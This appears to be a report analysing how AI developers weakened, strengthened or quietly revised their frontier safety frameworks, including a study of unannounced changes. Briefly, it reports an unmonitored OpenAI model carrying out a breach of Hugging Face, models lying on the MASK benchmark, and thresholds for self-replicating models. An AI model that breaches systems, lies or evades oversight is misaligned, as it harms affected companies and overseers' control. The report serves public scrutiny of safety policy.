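Anthropic has met some of these goals early. One was to bypass its own filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it did so on 6 October 2026, almost three months before the deadline. By April it had also launched its planned security research projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. But Anthropic chooses the goals and grades its own progress, and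 launching a research project is much easier than making a model safe from theft by a state.

By May 2026 the company had also published redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but its list of versions showed none for the two major rewrites, 2.0 and 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, but without one, readers had to compare the longest and most important revisions themselves. Redlines between consecutive versions also don't show the total change since 2023.

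### The pause of November 2026

Anthropic has paused some of its work since giving up the unconditional promise. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026).

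Anthropic was facing mounting criticism at the time from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies, as Nolan noted in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). Earlier that month, the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic activated part of its policy shortly before going public, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Amodei described the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral.

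These delays are evidence against the view that Anthropic will slow down only if an unconditional rule requires it. They are also somewhat at odds with the company's argument that pausing alone could make the world less safe, although a short delay is a far smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause promised in 2023. Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. The company can also decide for itself when to end a voluntary pause.

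### Gradual drift or a single break?

Anthropic's rewrite of its pause commitment doesn't fit the pattern of gradual drift, because it was mainly a single, announced change. Anthropic explained its reasons, and anyone could compare the new rule with the old one. Critics may still be right that the change was unjustified.

However, the exception for competitors widened in stages. In 2023 it covered only extreme emergencies. By 2025 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if one other developer behaved recklessly, and in 2026 competitors' behaviour became part of the main rule. In line with Karnofsky's argument, the earlier footnote may have made the 2026 change easier to defend, but Anthropic could have made the same change for its stated reasons alone.

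The changes to testing fit drift better. Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests, dropped the sixfold margin, took the choice of tests away from the board and finally removed the fourfold trigger. It gave a practical reason for most of these changes but did not publish an assessment of their combined effect. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in a similar way, but in fewer steps. It excluded targeted attacks by states, and then most threats from insiders with access.

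Other revisions made the policy stricter. Anthropic accepted the burden of showing that its models were below each threshold, began publishing Risk Reports and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over external reviews. But most of these changes improve how Anthropic assesses and reports risk, and they do not replace the fixed points at which it once had to stop.

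## What have other developers changed?

Other developers have revised their safety frameworks less often than Anthropic. Zhu's September 2026 collection contains five versions from xAI, four from Google DeepMind, and two each from OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. But one revision can contain many changes. Zhu counted 42 changes that altered OpenAI's commitments in the 2025 framework that replaced its first.

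### OpenAI's first framework and its replacement

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, before and after safeguards. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), kept only the high and critical levels.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Areas with thresholds | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
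| Condition for release | Risk of "medium" or below after safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Condition for further development | Risk of "high" or below after safeguards | For a Critical model, safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development |
| When OpenAI tests | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before release, and during development if forecasts justify it |
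| Outside checks | Independent third parties "will" audit the tests | Third parties test when OpenAI thinks a model warrants it |
| Emergency drills | At least yearly, as a recommended minimum | Lower priority |

Persuasion was the only area that OpenAI removed altogether. In 2023, a model was at the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Two years later, OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It planned to deal with persuasion through usage rules and misuse investigations, and thought many of the problems needed a society-wide response. The blogger thezvi replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that this doesn't excuse the company from doing its part, and pointed to the old Critical threshold. A model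 that persuasive could plausibly cause harm on that scale. This is less plausible at the lower levels, since a model at "medium" was only about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics without thresholds. It explained that much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so nobody outside government can study the risk fully, and that the materials are hard to get. It also moved a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help to this list, because it thought the threat was not yet well enough understood. In 2023, OpenAI had classed a model that could do this as Critical, which limited development. Under version 2, it planned instead to start tracking the ability formally and set a limit later.

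Of the thresholds it kept, OpenAI tightened the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and loosened the one for biology. In 2023, a model was Critical for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", or devise and carry out new kinds of attack by itself. In 2025, OpenAI changed the first condition to flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", which a model can meet much sooner. Under the old wording, Astra might not have counted as Critical in 2026. For biology, a model had been Critical if it enabled anyone to make a known weapon. Version 2 has no such condition, and a model that helps novices make known weapons is only High.

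OpenAI also changed how it judges safeguards. It had planned to rerun its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place and see whether the risk rating fell. It later concluded that this method was flawed. That view has some merit, because a determined attacker may still get past the safeguards of a model that refuses every question in a standard test. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately. But an internal committee and the company's leadership judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and they have no fixed level to judge against.

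#### Models derived from a cleared model

A footnote in version 2 covers models that OpenAI makes from one it has already tested, by distilling it (training a smaller model to imitate it), fine-tuning it on extra examples, or quantizing it (storing its numbers less precisely so that it costs less to run). If the original was below the High threshold, the new model "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have risen significantly.

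Exempting distilled and quantized models saves work where there is usually little danger, because these changes tend to make a model cheaper rather than more capable. The exemption is harder to defend for fine-tuned models. In 2023, OpenAI planned to test versions fine-tuned for misuse because fine-tuning can bring out dangerous abilities. It is also unclear from the footnote what a "significant" increase is measured from. If each new model is compared only with its parent, a family of models could become much more capable over several generations, as in the earlier example of eight releases that each add 10%. A stricter reading would prevent this. OpenAI has never determined that an untested descendant is below the threshold, so it could not use that model as the starting point for another exemption. Zhu found no mention of the footnote among the twelve items in OpenAI's list of changes.

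#### Outside access

In 2023 OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to models at release, in addition to audits. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, if OpenAI decides that a model warrants deeper testing, it works with third parties "when available and feasible". It sets similar conditions for outside tests of safeguards.

The earlier promise was weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could choose how often the audits took place and one of the company's worked examples assumed that it could find qualified auditors. Good auditors were scarce, so the later wording may be more realistic. But it makes OpenAI much less accountable to outsiders, because the company can decline a test without breaking any commitment. OpenAI nonetheless said in August 2026 that it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations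 test Astra.

In Version 2, OpenAI loosened some requirements, but it also introduced reports on what its models can do and how well its safeguards work, and required safeguards against misaligned models during some internal use. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new structure more sensible and welcomes the attention to misalignment. It also concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI generally didn't state how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

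### The rewrite OpenAI announced in 2026

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. It had specified security requirements for High models but not for Critical ones. If a model became Critical, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

The models arrived before the update. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity. A different unreleased OpenAI model had carried out the July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

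According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the framework OpenAI was rewriting dated back to 2023. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it would "evolve" the framework and needed a broader approach that went beyond it. The company had already paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it was still holding back its largest planned run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had stopped any development over safety concerns, and noted that the company's policy had committed it to pausing at this threshold.

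OpenAI paused the work on Astra that fell short of its new security controls and let some of the rest continue. Whether this kept the promise to halt depends on when OpenAI had specified its Critical safeguards. It had publicly described isolated test environments, restricted internet access and constant monitoring, but it had not added a Critical standard to the framework. A critic could argue that all capability work on Astra should have stopped until that standard existed. OpenAI could answer that it had promised to specify the safeguards, not to publish them in the framework first.

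The paused run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged the model's safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later. OpenAI therefore applied the 2025 thresholds to its first Critical model while working out the safeguards for that level.

Most changes to developers' practices that summer made them stricter. OpenAI began to require monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It also wanted stronger evidence throughout training that a model was behaving as intended. These changes are the opposite of drift, although they followed a breach that better monitoring might have caught.

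OpenAI has since published guidance rather than a new framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was working on a framework to codify this. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, described safeguards from research through to release. OpenAI appears not to have replaced the Preparedness Framework by then. A separate Frontier Governance Framework, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and Europe, and leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Until a new version appears, outsiders have to rely on a text written in 2025 and a series of later posts, and it is hard to know which of the newer practices OpenAI would consider binding.

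### Google DeepMind's AI research threshold

Google DeepMind has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Zhu quotes the wording from versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework, published in February and September 2025.

| | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | "Can or has been used to accelerate AI development" | "Has been used to accelerate AI development" |
| Effect on AI progress | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

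The doubling was only an example, so DeepMind never promised to act at exactly that point. There is also no agreed way to measure the speed of AI progress. But readers could tell from the example roughly what "substantially" meant. Without it, DeepMind could reasonably set the threshold at either 1.5 or 3 times the old rate.

The baseline also became vaguer, because "historical rates" could refer to either 2020–2024 or the period just before a new model arrives. Suppose AI progress reaches 1.6 times its 2020–2024 rate, and the next model speeds it up by another 50%. Progress is then 2.4 times as fast as in 2020–2024, well past a doubling, but only 1.5 times as fast as just before the model arrived.

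DeepMind's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened". The removal of the word "can" may be the most important change. Under version 2.0, a model could cross the threshold if it was capable of the acceleration, even if nobody had used it that way. Under the later wording, the acceleration must already have happened. An observed speed-up is easier to establish than a predicted one, which is an argument for the change, but waiting for one makes the threshold less useful as a warning.

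DeepMind mostly tightened its framework in version 3.1, released in 2026. By Zhu's count, it strengthened ten existing commitments, weakened six and added eleven. That is inconsistent with steady loosening, though counting commitments gives a major threshold the same weight as a minor reporting duty.

### Meta, xAI and Microsoft

In its 2025 framework, Meta wrote that if its tests showed a model had reached the "high" risk threshold, "we will not release the frontier AI externally". Version 2, from 2026, changed the instruction for that threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

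The reversal is less complete than the headings suggest. Meta had already planned to reduce the risk of high-risk models to a moderate level, which implies that it might release them afterwards. Under version 2, it still won't release such a model "unless we have strong additional evidence" that the safeguards can withstand attack and bring the risk down to moderate or lower. The main difference is that Meta now describes how a high-risk model can qualify for release, whereas the old text flatly prohibited it. Meta reported the change plainly in its change log. In the same revision, it added 57 commitments and strengthened slightly more existing ones than it weakened.

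Meta made an earlier, less noticeable edit in March 2025, when it replaced the file for version 1.1 with a slightly different text under the same version number. Among other changes, it removed the words "match or" from the description of the models the framework covered, so a model that equalled the best existing ones without surpassing them was no longer covered. A company catching up with its rivals could have released several powerful models in a row without applying its framework to any of them. Meta may have seen the edit as tidying, since it made other small corrections to the wording at the same time.

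Until June 2026, xAI required a model to have "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a benchmark that measures how often models lie under pressure, before releasing it. xAI had planned to add limits based on other tests, but it instead replaced this limit with a general criterion, "incorporating a margin of security", for deciding whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable.

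The old limit was generous, since a model that lied in 49% of the test cases would have passed. It also covered only one kind of behaviour, while the new criterion applies to every risk that xAI identifies. The European code of practice also calls for safety margins, so xAI may have been adapting its framework to the code. However, people outside xAI can no longer check whether a model meets the standard, as they could by running MASK and comparing the result with the old limit, because the new standard of acceptability has no number.

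Microsoft used to commit to discussing improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, saying it was aligning the schedule with its regulatory obligations. The European code of practice requires developers that sign it to assess their frameworks at least once a year. That rule was meant as a minimum, but Microsoft relaxed a stricter voluntary practice to match it.

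Several of these developers dropped a number that outsiders could have used. Naver, a South Korean internet company, also dropped its aim of evaluating systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. Numbers in the early frameworks were often guesses, and a bad number can be worse than a careful judgement. Adding a number does not make a threshold strict, either. In 2025 OpenAI specified that AI self-improvement becomes Critical if progress is five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. This is far more precise than "historical rates", but it is also a much higher bar than the doubling DeepMind once gave as its example.

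### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards, or treat a model as less dangerous, because a rival has released a comparable model with weaker protection. Williams and colleagues found such clauses in six developers' frameworks in October 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not have one in their first frameworks. Anthropic's clause has since become part of its main rule on when to pause. The table shows how the other five clauses worked at the time; some of those developers have since revised their frameworks.

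| Developer | What the developer compares its model with | What the comparison affects |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival's High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | The safeguards it requires |
| Google DeepMind | Public models with similar capabilities and weaker security | The level of security |
| Meta | A world without "this particular model" | Whether the model reaches the "critical" threshold |
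| Microsoft | Other available tools, including open-weight models | How much capability the model is judged to add |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, possibly including other models | Whether the model gives a "material" uplift |

OpenAI's clause has the most detailed conditions, including public notice and a promise to stay more protective than the rival. In early 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but kept a narrower provision on security. According to Zhu, it also allowed comparisons with competitors to inform release decisions.

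OpenAI and DeepMind make these adjustments after a model has reached a threshold, so they have to decide to depart from a written requirement. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compare their model with rivals' models when they measure whether it has reached the threshold, so a rival's release can keep their own model below it, with no departure to announce. Outsiders would find this much harder to notice, even though the practical result could be the same.

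OpenAI has a second, less visible way to take rivals into account. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models. The conditions on public notice and on staying more protective appear only in the competitor clause. OpenAI may intend them to govern any real reduction in safeguards, but as the text is written, a rival's release could influence a decision without anyone formally invoking the clause.

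### Does the total risk stay the same?

The case for competitor clauses is that safeguards on one model achieve little if criminals can get the same help from another. Safeguards also slow down work, cost money and block some legitimate users, so a developer that keeps them may take on these drawbacks without protecting anyone. Biologists sometimes argue similarly that one more laboratory handling a virus adds little risk if many already do. Williams and colleagues accept the intuition but note that those laboratories work under strict regulation. They also find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading its regulator to allow weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

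The argument depends on how the harm comes about, and it also requires a developer to know a good deal about its rivals. The developer has to establish that a rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards really are weaker, and that adopting similarly weak ones would add little risk. Public claims about a model may be incomplete or exaggerated, and companies keep some of their safeguards secret. Developers can test each other's released models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, but these tests may not reveal every safeguard. A developer that overestimates the danger of a rival's model is more likely to relax its own safeguards.

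Commercial pressure makes those mistakes more likely. Williams and colleagues point out that no framework openly cites competitive disadvantage as a reason for its clause, although safeguards can be slow and expensive to build. They add that strong safety can also be an advantage, because it may attract customers and staff and prepare a company for future regulation.

### When two developers cite each other

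Suppose developers A and B have equally capable models, and criminals attempt 100 attacks a year with whichever model is less protected. Strong safeguards let one attack through and weak safeguards let ten. This example uses invented numbers and the conditions most favourable to competitor clauses.

| | B has strong safeguards | B has weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A has strong safeguards | 1 | 10 |
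| A has weak safeguards | 10 | 10 |

*Attacks per year that get through.*

If B's safeguards are weak, ten attacks succeed whatever A does, so A can truthfully say that relaxing its safeguards won't increase the total risk. But once A relaxes them, B can make the same argument. Even if B's safeguards were weak only because of a temporary fault, B no longer has a reason to repair them, since criminals would use A's model instead. Neither developer can reduce the number of attacks alone, but together they could cut it from ten to one.

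Competitor clauses can start this process only after one developer's safeguards fall short, or appear to. A clause that refers only to a rival's current safeguards can then keep both developers at the lower level indefinitely. The effect could be larger with more than two developers. Williams and colleagues warn that a single defector might lead many companies to lower their safeguards at the same time.

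OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival offers some protection. If A and B had both made this promise and could measure safeguards accurately, they couldn't both rely on the clause at once, because each would have to be more protective than the other. But one of them could still lower its safeguards to just above the other's level.

The promise fails if each developer underestimates the other's safeguards. Suppose both start by blocking 99 attacks in 100. Each thinks the other blocks two fewer than it really does, and sets its own safeguards to block one more than that estimate. B believes A blocks 97, so it moves to 98. A then believes B blocks 96 and moves to 97. After ten moves in all, the weaker model blocks 89, so 11 attacks in 100 get through instead of one. Both developers tried to stay ahead of their rival at every move, and no single revision let through more than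 two extra attacks in 100.

Requiring each developer to stay at least two attacks ahead of its estimate would cover the error and keep the decline from starting, but in practice nobody knows how large the error is. OpenAI's requirement to announce each adjustment would help, since outsiders could read both companies' announcements and see that each was citing the other. If the developers had instead made the adjustment inside their tests, by counting the rival's model as part of the baseline, outsiders would have no such announcements to compare.

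## Do revisions mostly weaken commitments, and do developers say so?

When developers make a substantive change to an existing commitment, they usually weaken it. In their own accounts of revisions, they clearly identify only about a third of all substantive changes. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, reported both findings in September 2026 in the first study to systematically measure how much developers disclose when they revise their frameworks.

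### How Zhu counted

Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks, along with whatever each developer published to explain its revisions. Seven of the developers had issued at least two versions, which gave nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. The main results cover twelve of those pairs.

Zhu counted individual commitments, meaning any statement that a developer will or may do something, from "we must" down to "we may". Zhu looked for the counterpart of each older commitment in the newer version, then searched the newer version for commitments that were new. This produced 710 entries.

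A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, its threshold or trigger, who is responsible, how strong the obligation is, what the developer discloses, or what must follow from a given result. Rewording a commitment without changing its force doesn't count. Dropping an item from a list counts if the list begins with "including", because such a list defines what the commitment covers, but not if it begins with "for example".

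Zhu then examined what developers disclosed about each material change in their own accounts of the revision, such as changelogs or announcements.

| Code | What a reader could learn from the account | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | That the commitment changed, and in which direction | Meta recorded that it would now deploy "high" risk models with safeguards |
| Partly announced | That the commitment or its group changed, but not how | Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting" its review schedule, without adding that reviews would be rarer |
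| Silent | Nothing specific | OpenAI's list of changes left out the exemption for models derived from a cleared one |

Posts that employees write in a personal capacity don't count as part of the account, so Karnofsky's defence of Anthropic's version 3.0 didn't affect the company's result.

### The silent revision rate

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a developer's account does not identify. It has a strict and a lenient form, because a partly announced change could count either way:

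strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0. It announced 28, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is 67% (58 of 86). The lenient rate is 31% (27 of 86). In its account of this revision, which ran to more than 14,000 words, Anthropic explained at length why it had given up its promise to pause, but did not disclose that it had also stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

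| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
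| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | No account | No account | 65% |
| All | 480 | 64% | 30% | 75% |

*"Weakened" includes commitments that the developer removed or moved to another document.*

For the eight revisions with an account, the strict rate is 64% (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%) and the lenient rate is 30% (26% to 35%). The intervals estimate how much the rates might vary if the same process produced another set of revisions. They don't describe sampling error, because Zhu examined these revisions in full. The calculation treats every change as independent, but all the changes in one revision share a single account, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

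These rates leave out the five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline. Zhu gave those a rate of zero, because a redline shows every edit, and tested this on the change from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline marked all five material changes, two of which would otherwise have counted as silent on the strict reading. But readers of a redline still have to work out which edits matter and whether they loosen or tighten the policy.

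The rates also depend on what is counted. If a developer changes ten commitments on one topic and mentions only the topic, Zhu records ten partly announced changes. Zhu therefore repeated the count by section of the document, treating a section as announced if the account clearly identified at least one change in it. The strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Longer accounts were not clearly more informative. The strict rate correlated weakly with an account's length in words (−0.24) and more strongly with the number of separate items it listed (−0.58). Zhu concludes that listing changes helps, but the eight revisions provide little support for this, because the correlation nearly disappears (−0.13) after dividing the number of items by the number of material changes.

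### Which way the changes go

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%, with an interval of 70% to 80%) weakened, removed or relocated them. Only eight were relocations, which moved the commitment to a companion document or a list of non-binding recommendations. Leaving out any one developer gives a share between 67% and 78%, so no single company accounts for the result. Zhu counted mixed edits, which made a commitment stricter in one way and looser in another, as weakening it, but the share is still 70% without them.

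The 75% does not include the 173 commitments that developers added, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up 48% of all material changes. That share is probably too low, because some new commitments partly replace ones the developer removed. Zhu also overcounts Naver's additions, because the only public copy of Naver's 2024 framework in the count is an English summary. Still, leaving additions out makes the record look worse than it is. Developers also left more than 40% of the older commitments materially unchanged.

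A rewrite can improve a framework and still be counted as weakening many of its commitments. If a developer replaces ten specific rules about testing with one general standard, Zhu's method might record ten weakened or removed commitments, even if the new standard leads to better tests.

The count also gives every change the same weight. By Zhu's figures, OpenAI's 2025 revision weakened 30 of the 32 existing commitments it materially changed. Yet the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version "clearly better" than the old one, though still inadequate. OpenAI advertised "stronger requirements" in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

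Expert judgement can account for importance. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies and could weight the evidence as they saw fit. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause, while also publishing fuller frameworks. This broadly agrees with Zhu's account of weaker old commitments alongside many new ones. However, the panel was not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns.

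### Are weakenings harder to notice?

On the strict reading, developers were silent about 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings, a gap unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.022). On the lenient reading, the figures are 33% and 30%, a gap that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.74).

| Type of change | Announced | Partly announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or relocated (187) | 30% | 37% | 33% |
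| Strengthened (54) | 48% | 22% | 30% |
| Added (151) | 38% | 35% | 27% |

Developers leave out weakenings and strengthenings about equally often, but they describe strengthenings more clearly. Among the changes they mentioned, they made the direction clear for 68% of strengthenings and only 45% of weakenings. The most extreme case is Google DeepMind's version 3.1, for which the company clearly announced eight of the ten strengthenings and none of the six weakenings.

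The evidence for this gap is thinner than the evidence that most changes are weakenings. It rests on 54 strengthenings, and four of the eight revisions contained four or fewer each. It also depends on the distinction between "announced" and "partly announced", which the coders disagreed about most.

Most of those coders were language models. Anthropic's Claude helped with the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries one by one and spot-checked the rest. Claude repeated the coding three times, and Zhu re-examined the 249 entries where any repeat disagreed with the existing codes. Fresh copies of Claude also recoded those 249 entries without seeing Zhu's answers. These checks cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, mainly because Zhu moved many changes from "silent" to "partly announced". The strict rate was much steadier, falling only from 67% to 64%.

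Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries. Their agreement with Zhu on whether a developer had announced a change was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The gap between weakenings and strengthenings remained after the earlier rounds of recoding, but no human except Zhu, who also wrote the coding rules, has checked it. A model from another company would also have been a useful check, since Anthropic's own revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes counted in the silent revision rate.

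The rate doesn't show that anyone meant to hide a change. Zhu first considers Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy, in which the people who write changelogs describe the changes they intended and may not notice the others. This could explain why developers omit changes, but not why they describe weakenings less clearly. Another explanation from sociology is decoupling, in which how an organisation presents itself differs from what it does. This would make unfavourable changes less visible. But Zhu does not infer a motive, because the people who write changelogs may be more enthusiastic about the new measures they worked on.

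### Did California's law make a difference?

Since 1 January 2026, section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code has required large developers to publish and justify any material modification to their frameworks within 30 days. In Zhu's data, the strict rate rose from 60% for the three revisions before that date to 67% for the five after it, and the lenient rate rose from 23% to 35%.

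This comparison is little help in judging the law's effect, because the two groups contain different companies. Only two developers appear in both. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%.

Anthropic's result may not concern the document that the law covers. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The compliance framework has its own changelog, but Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions, so outsiders could not check the changelog against them.

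There is also little reason to expect the law to lower the silent revision rate. It requires developers to justify a modification, which they can do without listing everything that changed.

### Scores and case logs

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI developers' risk management, scored the frameworks of the same twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

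These scores measure what a company has written in its policy, not how well the policy works. A developer could earn a high mark for defining a threshold clearly even if it set the threshold too high to catch a dangerous model. The scores also go out of date when a company revises its policy, and Anthropic's 34% applies only to version 2.2.

Two developers revised their frameworks during Stelling and colleagues' study, so the researchers could see how the edits affected the scores. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind stopped naming the internal councils that oversee its framework. Every change that Stelling and colleagues list for the two companies lowered a score. In the same Google DeepMind revision, Zhu counted seventeen weakenings but also seven strengthenings and eight additions.

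The two studies also judge Anthropic's version 3.0 differently. Stelling and colleagues praise the company for explaining its reasons in public, and argue that without such explanations outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer is adapting or weakening its commitments. Anthropic fully defended its main decision, but Zhu finds that its explanation clearly identifies only 28 of the 86 changes.

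The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, keeps a log called Watchtower that records edits to safety policies, including unannounced ones, as well as suspected violations. Because the log collects problems, it can't show how common they are, but it includes cases that a comparison of two policy texts would miss.

Gallagher reports that xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week after adopting its 50% limit on dishonesty in August 2025. The model scored 71.9%, but xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. In February 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity, a rating that appeared to require safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also act independently for long periods. Neither company had to edit its framework to release these models, so Zhu's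 method would have recorded no change.

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had promised in May to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control, but published no tiers for its next three major releases. The company said it was confident it had complied and pointed to its assessments under the Preparedness Framework. The dispute is about whether OpenAI followed its current rules, not whether it weakened them.

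### From weaker wording to a passed threshold

A single edit can allow a developer to release a more dangerous model, even though weakening many other commitments might not. Suppose a developer tightens nineteen reporting duties and, in the same revision, raises its threshold for biological weapons. Only 5% of the changes weaken a commitment, but the developer can now release a model it would previously have held back.

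Zhu's data on thresholds are more directly relevant. Developers made 69 material changes to thresholds and to the events that trigger testing. Where they published an account, they did not mention 18% of these changes, the lowest share of any category, and did not make the direction clear for another 42%. A careful reader would therefore usually learn that something about the thresholds had changed, but would often have to compare the documents to find out what.

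An important change can also go unannounced in a revision with a low overall rate. Anthropic's first major revision had a lenient rate of only 15%, but by Zhu's coding, one of its twelve silent changes weakened the original promise to pause.

Zhu also compares each version only with the one before it, so the method does not measure the total change since the first version. To show that a developer has passed its original threshold, someone has to compare a model's test results with the original text.

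Stelling and colleagues describe a case at xAI, whose draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. xAI could fairly reply that a draft is not a commitment. But it published no explanation of the revision, so outsiders cannot tell whether it dropped the thresholds because they were badly chosen or because Grok 4 had already passed them.

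## How have developers re-estimated models close to a threshold?

Readers can see that a threshold has moved by comparing two versions of a framework, but the developer also has to decide which models have reached it. Anthropic has published a long record of such decisions about AI that automates or greatly speeds up AI research and AI that helps people make biological weapons. In 2026 it changed its definitions of both thresholds while also revising its estimates. Either kind of change can leave a model below a threshold, but the two need different justifications.

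### From test results to a verdict

Testers usually try to rule out a danger by choosing tasks that any dangerous model could do, such as answering hard questions about growing a virus or repairing a faulty program for training AI. If the model fails even though the testers tried hard enough to draw out its abilities, the developer can conclude that it falls short of the threshold. A pass is much less informative, because the tasks are easier than the dangerous work they stand for. A model that can repair a training program may still be unable to choose a worthwhile research question.

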